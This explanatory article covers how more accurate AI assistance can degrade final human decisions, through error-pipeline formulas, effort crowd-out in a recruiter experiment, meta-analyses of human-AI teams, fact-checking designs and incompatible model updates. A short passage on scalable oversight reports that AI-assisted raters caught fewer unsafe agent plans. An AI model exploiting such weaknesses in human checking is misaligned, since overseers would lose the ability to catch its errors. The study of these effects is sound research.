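# How better AI assistance can make the final human decision worse

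## What it means for better assistance to worsen a decision

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees an AI system's output and then makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist may read a scan with a suggested diagnosis beside it, or a fact-checker may see a model's verdict on a sentence before ruling on it. Hundreds of experiments since 2020 have measured how well people decide with such help. A more accurate AI usually leads to more accurate final decisions, but in some experiments the final decisions got worse after one part of the process improved.

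Better AI assistance can worsen a decision because the AI is part of a pipeline, a decision process in which the output of one stage is the input of the next. Someone who installs a better AI changes an early stage but cares about the end-to-end outcome, meaning the quality of the final decision. A person works between that early stage and the final decision, and people look harder when they expect to find more.

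### Two ways for a checked answer to be wrong

In the simplest pipeline an AI proposes an answer and a person checks it, then accepts or changes it. The final answer is wrong if the AI erred and the person let the error through, or if the AI was right and the person replaced its answer with a wrong one. So

final error = e·m + (1 − e)·w

where e is the share of AI answers that are wrong, m is the share of those wrong answers that the person misses, and w is the share of right answers that the person wrongly overturns.

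*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For pipelines, it is more useful to define over-reliance narrowly, as accepting a wrong output that the person could have caught. Under that definition, m includes both over-reliance and errors that this particular checker could not have caught, so vigilance alone will not bring m to zero.

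Suppose for now that the checker never changes a right answer to a wrong one, so w = 0. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and the checker misses 40% of its errors, then 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of final answers are wrong. Now suppose a better AI is wrong only 10% of the time, but the checker misses 90% of its errors because they are so rare. Then 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% of final answers are wrong, so the final error rate rises even though the AI's error rate has halved.

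In general, replacing AI 1 with a more accurate AI 2 does harm when

e₂m₂ + (1 − e₂)w₂ > e₁m₁ + (1 − e₁)w₁.

When w = 0, this reduces to m₂/m₁ > e₁/e₂, so the miss rate has to grow by a larger factor than the AI's error rate shrinks. This condition is hard to meet because m cannot exceed 1. For example, if a checker already misses more than half of the AI's errors, halving those errors cannot make the final decisions worse. When w is above zero, a person who defers more also overturns fewer right answers, which usually offsets some of the harm from missing more errors.

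*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works out how far m would move for a worker who weighs minutes of checking against the time lost to errors that slip through. Suppose that an error takes κ minutes to find on average, R minutes to repair, and c minutes to clean up if it escapes, and that the chance of not yet having found it decays exponentially with checking time. With the best amount of checking, the share of finished work that is defective, e·m, is κ/(c − R) whatever the AI's error rate e, until the AI errs so rarely that checking takes more time than it saves. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, that share is about 0.85%. The worker checks for about 12 minutes and misses 8.5% of the errors if the AI errs 10% of the time, but checks for about 4 minutes and misses 42% if the AI errs 2% of the time.

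A worker who sensibly checks less when the AI improves therefore saves time, but the final work is no more or less accurate. The better AI makes the work less accurate only if the worker over-trusts it. If the same worker believes that the AI with a 2% error rate errs only 0.2% of the time, checking looks pointless, and 2% of the work goes out wrong, which is more than with the worse AI. Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on AI reviewers, not people. A reviewer told that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of the true rate checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than a correctly informed reviewer did. Mistakes remained in 22.5% of the briefs it reviewed, while the correctly informed reviewer let none through. Checking less because the AI seems good enough is called effort crowd-out, and the standard human example is an experiment with recruiters.

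Most measured behaviour stays on the side of the border where better assistance does not worsen the decision. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, computes error as reliance times the AI's failure rate, which is the first term of the formula with reliance in place of m. The model draws partly on an experiment in which laypeople predicted the outcomes of speed dates with an AI's help. They agreed with the AI about 75% of the time when its stated accuracy was 60%, and about 82% when it was 95%. With those figures, the error from misplaced reliance falls from 30% to about 4%. Agreement is only a rough substitute for m because it counts right and wrong recommendations together, but m would have to be very different from it to reverse the result.

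In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) had participants look for a perfect letter T among near-misses while a simulated AI drew a box around its guess. The researchers set the AI's accuracy between 50% and 95%. When a picture had no T and the AI boxed a wrong letter, participants could have seen the error at a glance, but those working with the 95% AI caught fewer of these errors than those working with the 50% AI. When the AI failed to mark a T, participants were less likely to find it than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy still rose with the AI's accuracy, because the drop in AI errors outweighed the higher miss rate on some of them.

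### Four findings that sound alike

"AI help made the decision worse" can mean that the team did worse than it would have with a weaker AI, worse than people alone, or worse than the AI alone. People also use the phrase when the team gained less than it could have. The worked example shows how much these meanings differ if we also assume that the checker working alone would be wrong 25% of the time.

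| Comparison for the team with the better AI (9% wrong) | Baseline | Worse? |
|---|---|---|
| The same person with the weaker AI | 8% wrong | Yes |
| The person alone | 25% wrong | No |
| The better AI alone | 10% wrong | No |
| The same AI with a checker who still caught 60% of errors | 4% wrong | Yes: a forgone gain |

This team achieves complementarity, meaning it does better than either the human or the AI alone, even though the upgrade made its decisions worse. An upgrade can also improve a team's decisions while ending its complementarity. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time, an old AI 65%, and the two together 70%. With a new AI that is right 85% of the time, the team is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy has risen by ten points, but it now does five points worse than its AI alone instead of five points better.

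Each comparison needs its own evidence. To show that a better AI makes decisions worse, an experimenter has to give comparable people two AIs of different quality. A team does worse than the AI alone when people spoil more of the AI's right answers than they correct wrong ones, that is, when (1 − e)·w exceeds e·(1 − m). If the team does worse than people alone, that suggests a problem with how people use the advice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who weighed all the evidence ideally would do at least as well with the AI as without it.

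Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, provide a real case with most of these numbers. They collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items that someone overseeing an AI might face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe, and took the most common answer among three raters. Unaided, these committees of three were right on 62.5% of items. Anthropic's Sonnet model alone was right on 65.3%. Committees whose raters saw three candidate answers from the model, with a reason for each, were right on 61.7%, slightly below the unaided committees and further below the model alone. Choosing the right source whenever either the unaided committee or the model was correct would have given 78.0%. The aided committees' shortfall from that figure is the forgone gain, and it is by far the largest of the gaps. The study did not compare a stronger AI with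 a weaker one.

The raters' average accuracy changed little because two large shifts nearly cancelled out. On items that the model got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time and assisted ones 20.6%, so m rose from 63% to 79%. On items that the model got right, the committees' own error rate, w, fell from about 24% to about 16%. The extra misses lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points, and the drop in spoiled answers raised it by 4.8. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons between conditions, so the assistance may not account for all of the difference. Still, an overseer can hardly treat the two shifts as interchangeable, because on one set of unsafe agent plans, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%.

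Headlines usually leave out the baseline, so two that seem to contradict each other can both be right. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* is about teams that perform worse than the AI alone, though it also acknowledges that AI help improves human performance. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that combining human and machine diagnoses is more accurate than using either alone, because the two make different errors that cancel out. The researchers in that study pooled the judgements, whereas in the experiments In-Mind describes, a person saw the AI's advice before deciding and so could copy its mistakes.

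### What the pooled experiments show

Much of this discussion goes back to one meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept only those that reported the performance of people alone, of the AI alone and of the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and yielding 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. This puts different measures, such as accuracy on bird photographs and error in house-price forecasts, on one scale. The pooling model accounts for the fact that results from the same experiment tend to be similar.

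The human-AI teams did clearly better than people alone (g = +0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). When MIT Sloan presented the work, it quoted Malone as saying that the combination "was statistically significantly worse". That is accurate for the second comparison, but readers could easily take it to mean that the teams did worse than people alone.

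The averages combine very different situations. In decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as producing text or images, the estimate was positive (g = +0.19), but it rested on only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Results depended more on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the team outperformed both (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

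Two tasks from one study illustrate the split, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) in both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified bird photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is still a hypothesis, but the skill would matter in nearly all the systems they pooled, because a human made the final decision in over 95% of them. The usual remedies, showing people the AI's confidence or its explanations, made no significant difference on average.

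None of this shows that improving an AI harms the team that uses it. The meta-analysis compares teams with the better of the human or the AI working alone, and that baseline rises as the AI improves. It does not test the same people with a weaker AI and then a stronger one. If anything, its results suggest the opposite, because people gained more than average from the AI's help when it outperformed them (g = +0.74 relative to people alone).

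The shortfall against the AI may also depend on whether people have a chance to learn. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, first circulated in 2025, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same 74 studies and coded whether participants could learn as they went along. Most could not, because the typical study was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right. The average effect against the better party was +0.12 in the 10 studies that gave such feedback and −0.17 in the rest. Neither average is clearly different from zero, and the interval for the difference between them also just includes zero.

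The contrast was sharper in studies that showed people the AI's explanations. The effect was −0.31 without feedback (from −0.48 to −0.11) and +0.30 with it (from −0.18 to 0.48), though the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes. It is plausible that explanations help only people who have had a chance to learn when those explanations mislead. But no study in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could produce the same pattern. The re-analysis does establish that the evidence was narrow, since most of these experiments measured m and w in people who had little experience with the system.

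The AI systems in these experiments were also far weaker than those of 2026. The studies predate frontier language models and mostly tested classifier-style tools (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using AI agents to find, read and code the papers. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of the human or AI alone (g = −0.35), so the shortfall has persisted through at least one generation of technology. Only 171 of the effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of this literature can't show whether the human added anything. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so even its newest studies tested models older than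 the current ones.

A human-AI team can be more accurate than the AI alone, even when the AI is more accurate than people overall, if each case goes to whichever is more likely to be right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this method, called hybridization, in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They had an AI check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences. It was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

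### Overseeing AI in stages

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking because of a larger problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. The 2016 definition concerns making effective use of limited human oversight in training AI, and the 2022 definition concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The proposed methods have more stages than the pipeline above. One AI gives an answer. A critic, an AI that looks for faults in another AI's output, may then comment on it, or two AIs may argue for opposing answers in a debate. A judge, the person or model that makes the final decision, reviews the answer and the arguments. Experiments on debate have had mixed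 results so far, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. The formula still applies, but m and w now depend on the critic or the debaters as well as on the judge. A sharper critic can lower m by pointing to real errors and raise w by persuading the judge to reject right answers, so testing the critic alone cannot show whether the final judgement will improve.

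## Recruiters who were given more accurate AI recommendations

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment on whether better AI crowds out human effort, Dell'Acqua paid 181 recruiters to screen job applications and randomly varied the accuracy of the AI that advised them. Recruiters whose AI was right about 85% of the time scored worse on a combined measure of correctness and confidence than those whose AI was right about 75% of the time. The two groups' shares of correct decisions did not reliably differ. The clearest difference was in the time they spent on each application.

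### How the experiment worked

The recruiters came from an online freelancing platform and had at least a year's experience in human resources. They earned their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, for about an hour's work, plus a bonus of up to $20 that depended on their accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whether to invite the applicant to an interview. They were to judge only mathematical ability and could invite as many applicants as they liked. They clicked a button to reveal a section of the CV, so the software could record their clicks and time.

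Real hiring data rarely show whether a decision was right. Dell'Acqua avoided this problem by building the applications from the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), in which the OECD tests the skills of working-age adults in 24 countries. This gave him a maths score for every applicant, and a decision counted as correct if it correctly placed the applicant's score above or below a fixed threshold.

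One group of recruiters had no AI. A second received "perfect predictions", which were the true answers. The other two groups received predictions from real algorithms from an earlier experiment, in which about 400 software engineers had tried to predict maths ability from the same data. The "good AI" was the best of those algorithms and was right about 85% of the time. The "bad AI" combined two middling ones and was right about 75% of the time. Dell'Acqua told recruiters in advance how accurate their AI was.

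Recruiters first judged four applications without AI and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then judged eight with their assigned AI, again with feedback, to get used to it. These 12 applications did not affect their pay. Recruiters received no feedback on the last 32, and the main results use only those. After Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, 5,184 decisions remained.

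### What changed and what did not

The table gives the average for recruiters without AI and the estimated difference for each of the other groups. Standard errors are in brackets, and the true difference probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. The last column is the share of recommendations that recruiters followed.

| Group | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10 | Seconds per application | Clicks | Followed the AI |
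|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 | – |
| 75% AI | +3.1 points (1.5) | +0.29 (0.13) | +10.0 (2.8) | +0.7 (0.4) | 53.1% (1.4) |
| 85% AI | +2.1 points (1.4) | +0.08 (0.12) | −1.4 (1.7) | +0.2 (0.4) | 73.9% (0.8) |
| Perfect predictions | +12.5 points (1.8) | +0.76 (0.13) | −1.4 (1.7) | +0.1 (0.4) | 84.9% (1.5) |

Recruiters using the two imperfect AIs differed by one percentage point in correct decisions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The data are compatible with the better AI lowering accuracy by about four points, raising it by about two, or anything in between. The evidence for a gap is stronger on the 10-point score (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy). That score also depends on the recruiter's stated confidence. A confident correct decision earns 10, a hesitant correct one 6, a hesitant wrong one 5 and a confident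 wrong one 1. Recruiters with the weaker AI may therefore have been better at knowing when they were right, without being right much more often.

Some retellings overstate these results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* in which recruiters with the high-quality AI make worse decisions than recruiters with no AI. On both measures, the estimates for both AI groups are higher than those for recruiters working alone, although the improvement for the 85% AI is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

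The evidence for an effect on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with 19 for those with the 85% AI and 20 for those without AI. The weaker AI made its users work longer, while recruiters with the better AI worked about as long as those with none, rather than slacking off as the phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" suggests. Users of the weaker AI hardly clicked more than the others, so most of their extra time probably went into reading and thinking about the same information.

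Too much trust cannot fully explain the poor results with the better AI either. As Collins points out, recruiters with the 85% AI were only about 74% accurate, so they would have done far better by copying it. The AI's mistakes could account for at most 15 of the 26 percentage points they lost, so at least 11 must have come from overturning correct recommendations. Recruiters with the perfect AI also overturned correct recommendations. Dell'Acqua had told them that their AI was right more than 99% of the time, yet they rejected about 15% of its recommendations and were 84.8% accurate.

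The figures for how often recruiters followed each AI are a poor guide to how many of its errors they caught. A recruiter who ignored the 75% accurate AI and was right 72.3% of the time would still agree with it in about 61% of cases, if their errors were unrelated to the AI's. The reported figure is 53%, so either the measure is not simple agreement or recruiters deliberately contradicted the weaker AI.

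Dell'Acqua also estimates that recruiters scored lower because they followed the better AI more often (a drop of 1.08, with a standard error of 0.59). This estimate adds little because it is essentially the gap in scores between the two groups divided by the gap in how often they followed the AI. It also assumes that an AI's quality affects accuracy only through how often people follow it, but better recommendations should also raise accuracy directly.

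The paper attributes its results to experienced recruiters. Among the 72% who reported considerable recruiting experience, the AI with 75% accuracy raised the share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points (standard error 1.7), compared with 0.4 points (2.6) among the rest. Perfect predictions helped the experienced recruiters less, raising their share by 10.9 points (2.3), compared with 16.8 (3.0) for the others. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced people rely more on their own judgement, which helps when the AI is mediocre and hurts when it is perfect. That is plausible, but chance could produce subgroup differences of this size. There is also little sign that users of the weaker AI kept improving, although the paper's abstract suggests they did. Their advantage over recruiters without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications and 3.1 in the second.

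### Why a better AI could reduce accuracy in theory

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) supplied the idea behind the experiment and also used the phrase "fall asleep at the wheel". In its model, a firm has an AI that finds the best option with probability E and an employee who can find it by making an effort. If the AI has the final say, the employee's effort matters only when the AI finds nothing. This happens less often with a more capable AI, so the employee has less reason to look, which makes AI quality and human effort substitutes.

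In their simplest example, the employee's chance of success is 1 − E. If the employee and the firm also want the same thing, the chance that either the AI or the employee finds the best option is E + (1 − E)². This is 100% with no AI, 75% when E is one half, and 100% again with a perfect AI. A firm with a mediocre AI might therefore prefer a worse one, or none. Athey and colleagues also show that a better AI always benefits the firm if the employee's goals differ enough from the firm's, or if the employee's effort does not respond too strongly to the AI's quality.

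Dell’Acqua turns this into a model of screening. An applicant is either suitable or not, and the recruiter starts with a probability p that they are suitable. The AI produces a score s between 0 and 1. Its precision is a number a, which determines how likely each score is:

suitable applicant: a·s^(a−1)

unsuitable applicant: a·(1 − s)^(a−1)

When a = 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of applicant, so the score is useless. As a grows, suitable applicants' scores bunch up near 1 and unsuitable applicants' scores near 0. By Bayes' rule, the recruiter's updated probability that the applicant is suitable, called the posterior, is

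p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)].

The recruiter can now go along with the AI or investigate. A correct decision is worth 1. Investigating always reveals the truth but takes effort, which reduces that value by C, where C is less than one half, so investigating is worth 1 − C. Going along with the AI is worth the probability that it is right. The recruiter therefore investigates only when the posterior lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI pushes more posteriors outside that range, so the recruiter investigates fewer applicants.

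Suppose half of the applicants are suitable and C is 0.1. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the recruiter investigates 80% of applicants and gets 1.0% of decisions wrong. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the recruiter investigates only 49% and gets 1.6% wrong. The recruiter's accuracy is perfect at both extremes, because the recruiter investigates everyone when the AI is useless, and a perfect AI makes no mistakes. Accuracy is lower in between, which gives the U shape that Dell'Acqua derives.

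The recruiter in this model is not making a mistake, because the effort saved by the better AI matters more to them than the accuracy lost. An employer who cares only about accuracy is worse off. Because of the recruiter's tradeoff, accuracy can fall by at most C times the drop in the share of applicants investigated, a limit of about three percentage points in the example.

The effect of better AI also depends on what the employer counts as success. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who can use the effort saved by the AI to take on more projects. In their model, total output rises with the AI's quality if the worker judges that quality correctly, and can fall only if the worker overestimates it. Lijo's model of checking time has a similar condition.

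### If effort does not guarantee the right answer

Dell'Acqua assumes in his model that recruiters who make an effort are always right, but without AI the recruiters in his experiment were right 72.3% of the time. He acknowledges that this assumption is a simplification and says that without it the curve would look like a J instead of a U. Dropping it also changes what the model predicts for his own experiment. The table keeps the other assumptions of the worked example but adds a version in which investigating produces a yes-or-no opinion that is right 72.3% of the time.

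| Accuracy of the AI alone | Model: effort is always right | Model: effort is right 72.3% of the time | Recruiters in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| 60% | almost 100% | 71.3% | – |
| 75% | 99.0% | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| 85% | 98.4% | 86.9% | 74.4% |
| 95% | 99.1% | 95.5% | – |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 84.8% |

With fallible effort, accuracy still dips slightly, but the dip occurs when the AI is weaker than the recruiter. Going from the 75% AI to the 85% AI raises accuracy by about eight points, and making effort more or less burdensome in the model would not reverse this. The recruiters might have exceeded 72.3% if they had tried harder. But even if effort were right 95% of the time, accuracy would still be slightly higher with the better AI, at about 95% against 94%. The model predicts harm in the range that Dell'Acqua tested only if effort is nearly infallible.

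The model also doesn't explain why recruiters with the 75% AI worked longer than those with no AI, because in the model any useful AI reduces effort. A second theorem in the paper holds that people who distrust an AI make better decisions, since distrust leads them to investigate. That conclusion depends on the same assumption, and distrust led to worse decisions when recruiters rejected perfect predictions. The recruiters' results seem to come less from sensibly saving effort than from putting too much weight on their own judgement.

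### Fact-checkers who saw the AI's confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; updated August 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general rule that better AI information backfires. People recruited online judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

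In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability for each one. Agarwal and colleagues used the answers to estimate V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI gives a probability of x. They call V a sufficient statistic, meaning that a designer who knows V doesn't need to know anything else about how people think or how hard they try.

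The shape of V determines how much to tell people. Suppose the AI rates one statement at 50% and another at 90%. A designer could pass on both numbers or tell people "70%" in both cases. If V is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), the average of V(0.5) and V(0.9) is at least as high as V(0.7), so passing on the exact numbers is at least as good. A better AI gives probabilities closer to 0 and 1. By the same reasoning, it cannot make people less accurate if V is convex and people respond to a given probability in the same way whichever AI it comes from.

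In Dell'Acqua's model, V is not convex. It equals 1 wherever the recruiter investigates, drops suddenly to 1 − C where the recruiter starts to rely on the AI, and then rises back to 1. Strong effort crowd-out causes this drop. In the fact-checking data, the estimated V is close to convex, and a statistical test gives no evidence against convexity (p = 0.96).

The AI's help did crowd out effort. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI rated it 50% likely. In the second stage of the experiment, showing the AI's probabilities cut the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share of statements for which people reported using outside sources from 69% to 63%. But this did little damage to their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the accuracy of people's independent opinions fell by 0.1 points overall, which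 is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

The second stage used new participants, who each judged 40 statements, to compare five designs. The AI alone was right on 73.3% of statements.

| Design | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, knowing only that about 65% of statements are true | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% |
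| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when it is confident, and people decide the rest with its exact probability | 74.9% |

All of these results were within 1.6 points of the predictions from the first-stage estimate of V. Seeing the AI's probabilities raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 points, so the information helped much more than the lost effort hurt. The best design, a form of hybridization, gave people only the statements that the AI rated between 33% and 69%, and seeing the AI's probability made almost no difference on those.

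On cases where the AI was confident, people did worse than it did because they overruled it too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence. Of the statements that participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting people's excessive faith in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. The recruiters who rejected correct recommendations may also have been overconfident.

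Agarwal and colleagues also used V to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web search, it was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. They predict that people who saw its probabilities would be right on 83.0%, up from 74.1% with GPT-4o on the same sample but still below the AI alone. The best design would send 13.9% of statements to people, but would be only 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone. The AI's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

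### Why the two experiments point in different directions

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol assumes that people would respond to a 90% rating from a very good AI as they did to a 90% rating from GPT-4o. The two experiments are hardest to compare on this point. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was overall, and an overall reputation can make people relax on every case. The fact-checkers learned how sure the AI was about each statement, so they could put in less effort only where it was confident. They all worked with the same AI, so the experiment did not test whether a better reputation would have made them careless on every statement.

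Effort probably also helped the fact-checkers more, because they could look up a statement and settle it, whereas recruiters could not learn an applicant's maths score from a short CV, however carefully they read it. This should have made crowd-out more harmful in fact-checking, so it does not explain why the harm appeared among recruiters. The recruiters had less chance to notice that they were overruling good advice, because their feedback stopped after 12 applications, while the fact-checkers found out after every statement whether they had been right. The recruiters were also professionals, while the fact-checkers were members of the public.

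Pay is a less likely explanation. The recruiters' bonus came to at most about 60 cents per scored application, similar to what the fact-checkers could earn per statement. How a bonus is targeted may matter more than its size. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a uniform bonus for accuracy did not improve human-AI teams, while a bonus for the cases where human input was most valuable produced a small but reliable gain. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI improves and errors become rarer.

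The difference in sample size may explain more than any of this. Dell'Acqua compared about 40 recruiters per group, while Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people in the first stage and about 2,000 in the second. Estimates from small samples vary widely, so the recruiter experiment cannot rule out a modest benefit from the better AI, though ten extra points of AI accuracy brought no detectable gain in correct decisions.

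Two other experiments randomly assigned people to AI models of different quality. Both results are more consistent with people missing some of the benefit of a better model than with a better model making their work worse. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or none. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) also used 13 models, for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The quality of the models' own work rose steadily with computing power, but the quality of the work that people produced with them stayed flat.

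The recruiter study remains a single working paper. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls its results "clear and striking" but cites it as a 2022 working paper. Dell'Acqua registered his hypotheses and both accuracy measures before contacting any recruiters, but the paper describes the registration as embargoed, so readers could not check the analysis against it.

Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better one had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The praise could have changed their behaviour as much as the numbers or the recommendations did. Collins suspects that the accuracy result would not replicate, though he is more optimistic about the effect on time and effort. He suggests an experiment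 that mixes the wordings, for example by giving recruiters the 85% AI with the more guarded description. If they kept checking, an employer could use the better AI without losing the recruiters' attention.

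## An AI update that was more accurate but failed in unfamiliar places

A better AI can mislead people even when they are paying full attention. People who work with an AI learn where it goes wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* with a game in which an AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. When the new version failed on objects the old one had judged correctly, players did worse than they would have with the old version.

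### A game about when to trust an assistant

Crowdworkers labelled 150 objects, one at a time, as defective or not. They saw features such as each object's shape, colour and size, along with a recommendation from an AI named Marvin. They could accept the recommendation or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

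The true labels were random, so nobody could learn to spot a defective object. Players could learn only the rule that determined when Marvin was wrong. For example, Marvin might fail on blue squares. With an 80% accurate AI, accepting every answer or computing every answer earned nothing on average, so a player's earnings measured how well they had learned the rule.

The update came at round 75. For one group, Marvin's errors became rarer but stayed within the same rule. A second group got a compatible update, meaning that the new version was right wherever the old one had been. For example, errors that had occurred on blue squares might now occur only on small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right.

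The team performed better with compatible updates than with no update, and worse with incompatible ones. Performance dropped after the change, then stabilised as players learned the new rule. This is direct evidence of a team doing worse than it would have with a weaker AI. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), the workshop version of the paper, shows the result as a graph without a significance test, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

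Suppose Marvin fails on the 20 blue squares in every 100 objects, and a player knows this. The player computes the blue squares and accepts the other 80 recommendations, which earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents under the game's payoffs. An update then cuts the errors to 15, but they are now all on red circles. A player who has not noticed still computes the blue squares and accepts 15 wrong recommendations, earning 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents.

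| Marvin's errors per 100 objects | Earnings if the player follows the old rule | Earnings if the player knows the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20, all on blue squares (no update) | 320 cents | – |
| 15, all on blue squares (compatible) | 320 cents | 340 cents |
| 15, all on red circles (incompatible) | 20 cents | 340 cents |

In the error formula, e has fallen from 0.20 to 0.15, but m has risen from 0 to 1. A player who had learned nothing and accepted every AI recommendation would now earn 100 cents, five times as much as the player using the outdated rule.

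### How compatible real updates are

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every classifier, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. The incompatible update in the worked example scores 65/80, or 81%, so the example does not exaggerate how many of the old version's right answers an update can lose.

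However, those classifiers still made many errors. If an AI that is right 99% of the time replaces one that is right 95% of the time, new errors can affect at most 1% of cases, and the score cannot fall below about 99%. Incompatibility can therefore do less damage as AI systems approach perfect accuracy, unless the remaining errors are very serious.

A developer can also train for compatibility. Training usually minimises a loss, L, which penalises wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues instead minimise L + λD, where D is the same penalty counted only on cases that the old version got right. A larger λ penalises new errors more heavily relative to old ones. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility while giving up little accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

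### Accuracy counts only where the user accepts the answer

Where an AI fails can matter even if it never changes. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the case alone. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving takes effort worth λ. If the AI's recommendation is right with probability p and the user's own solution with probability a, the expected utility is

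accept: (1 + β)·p − β

solve: (1 + β)·a − β − λ.

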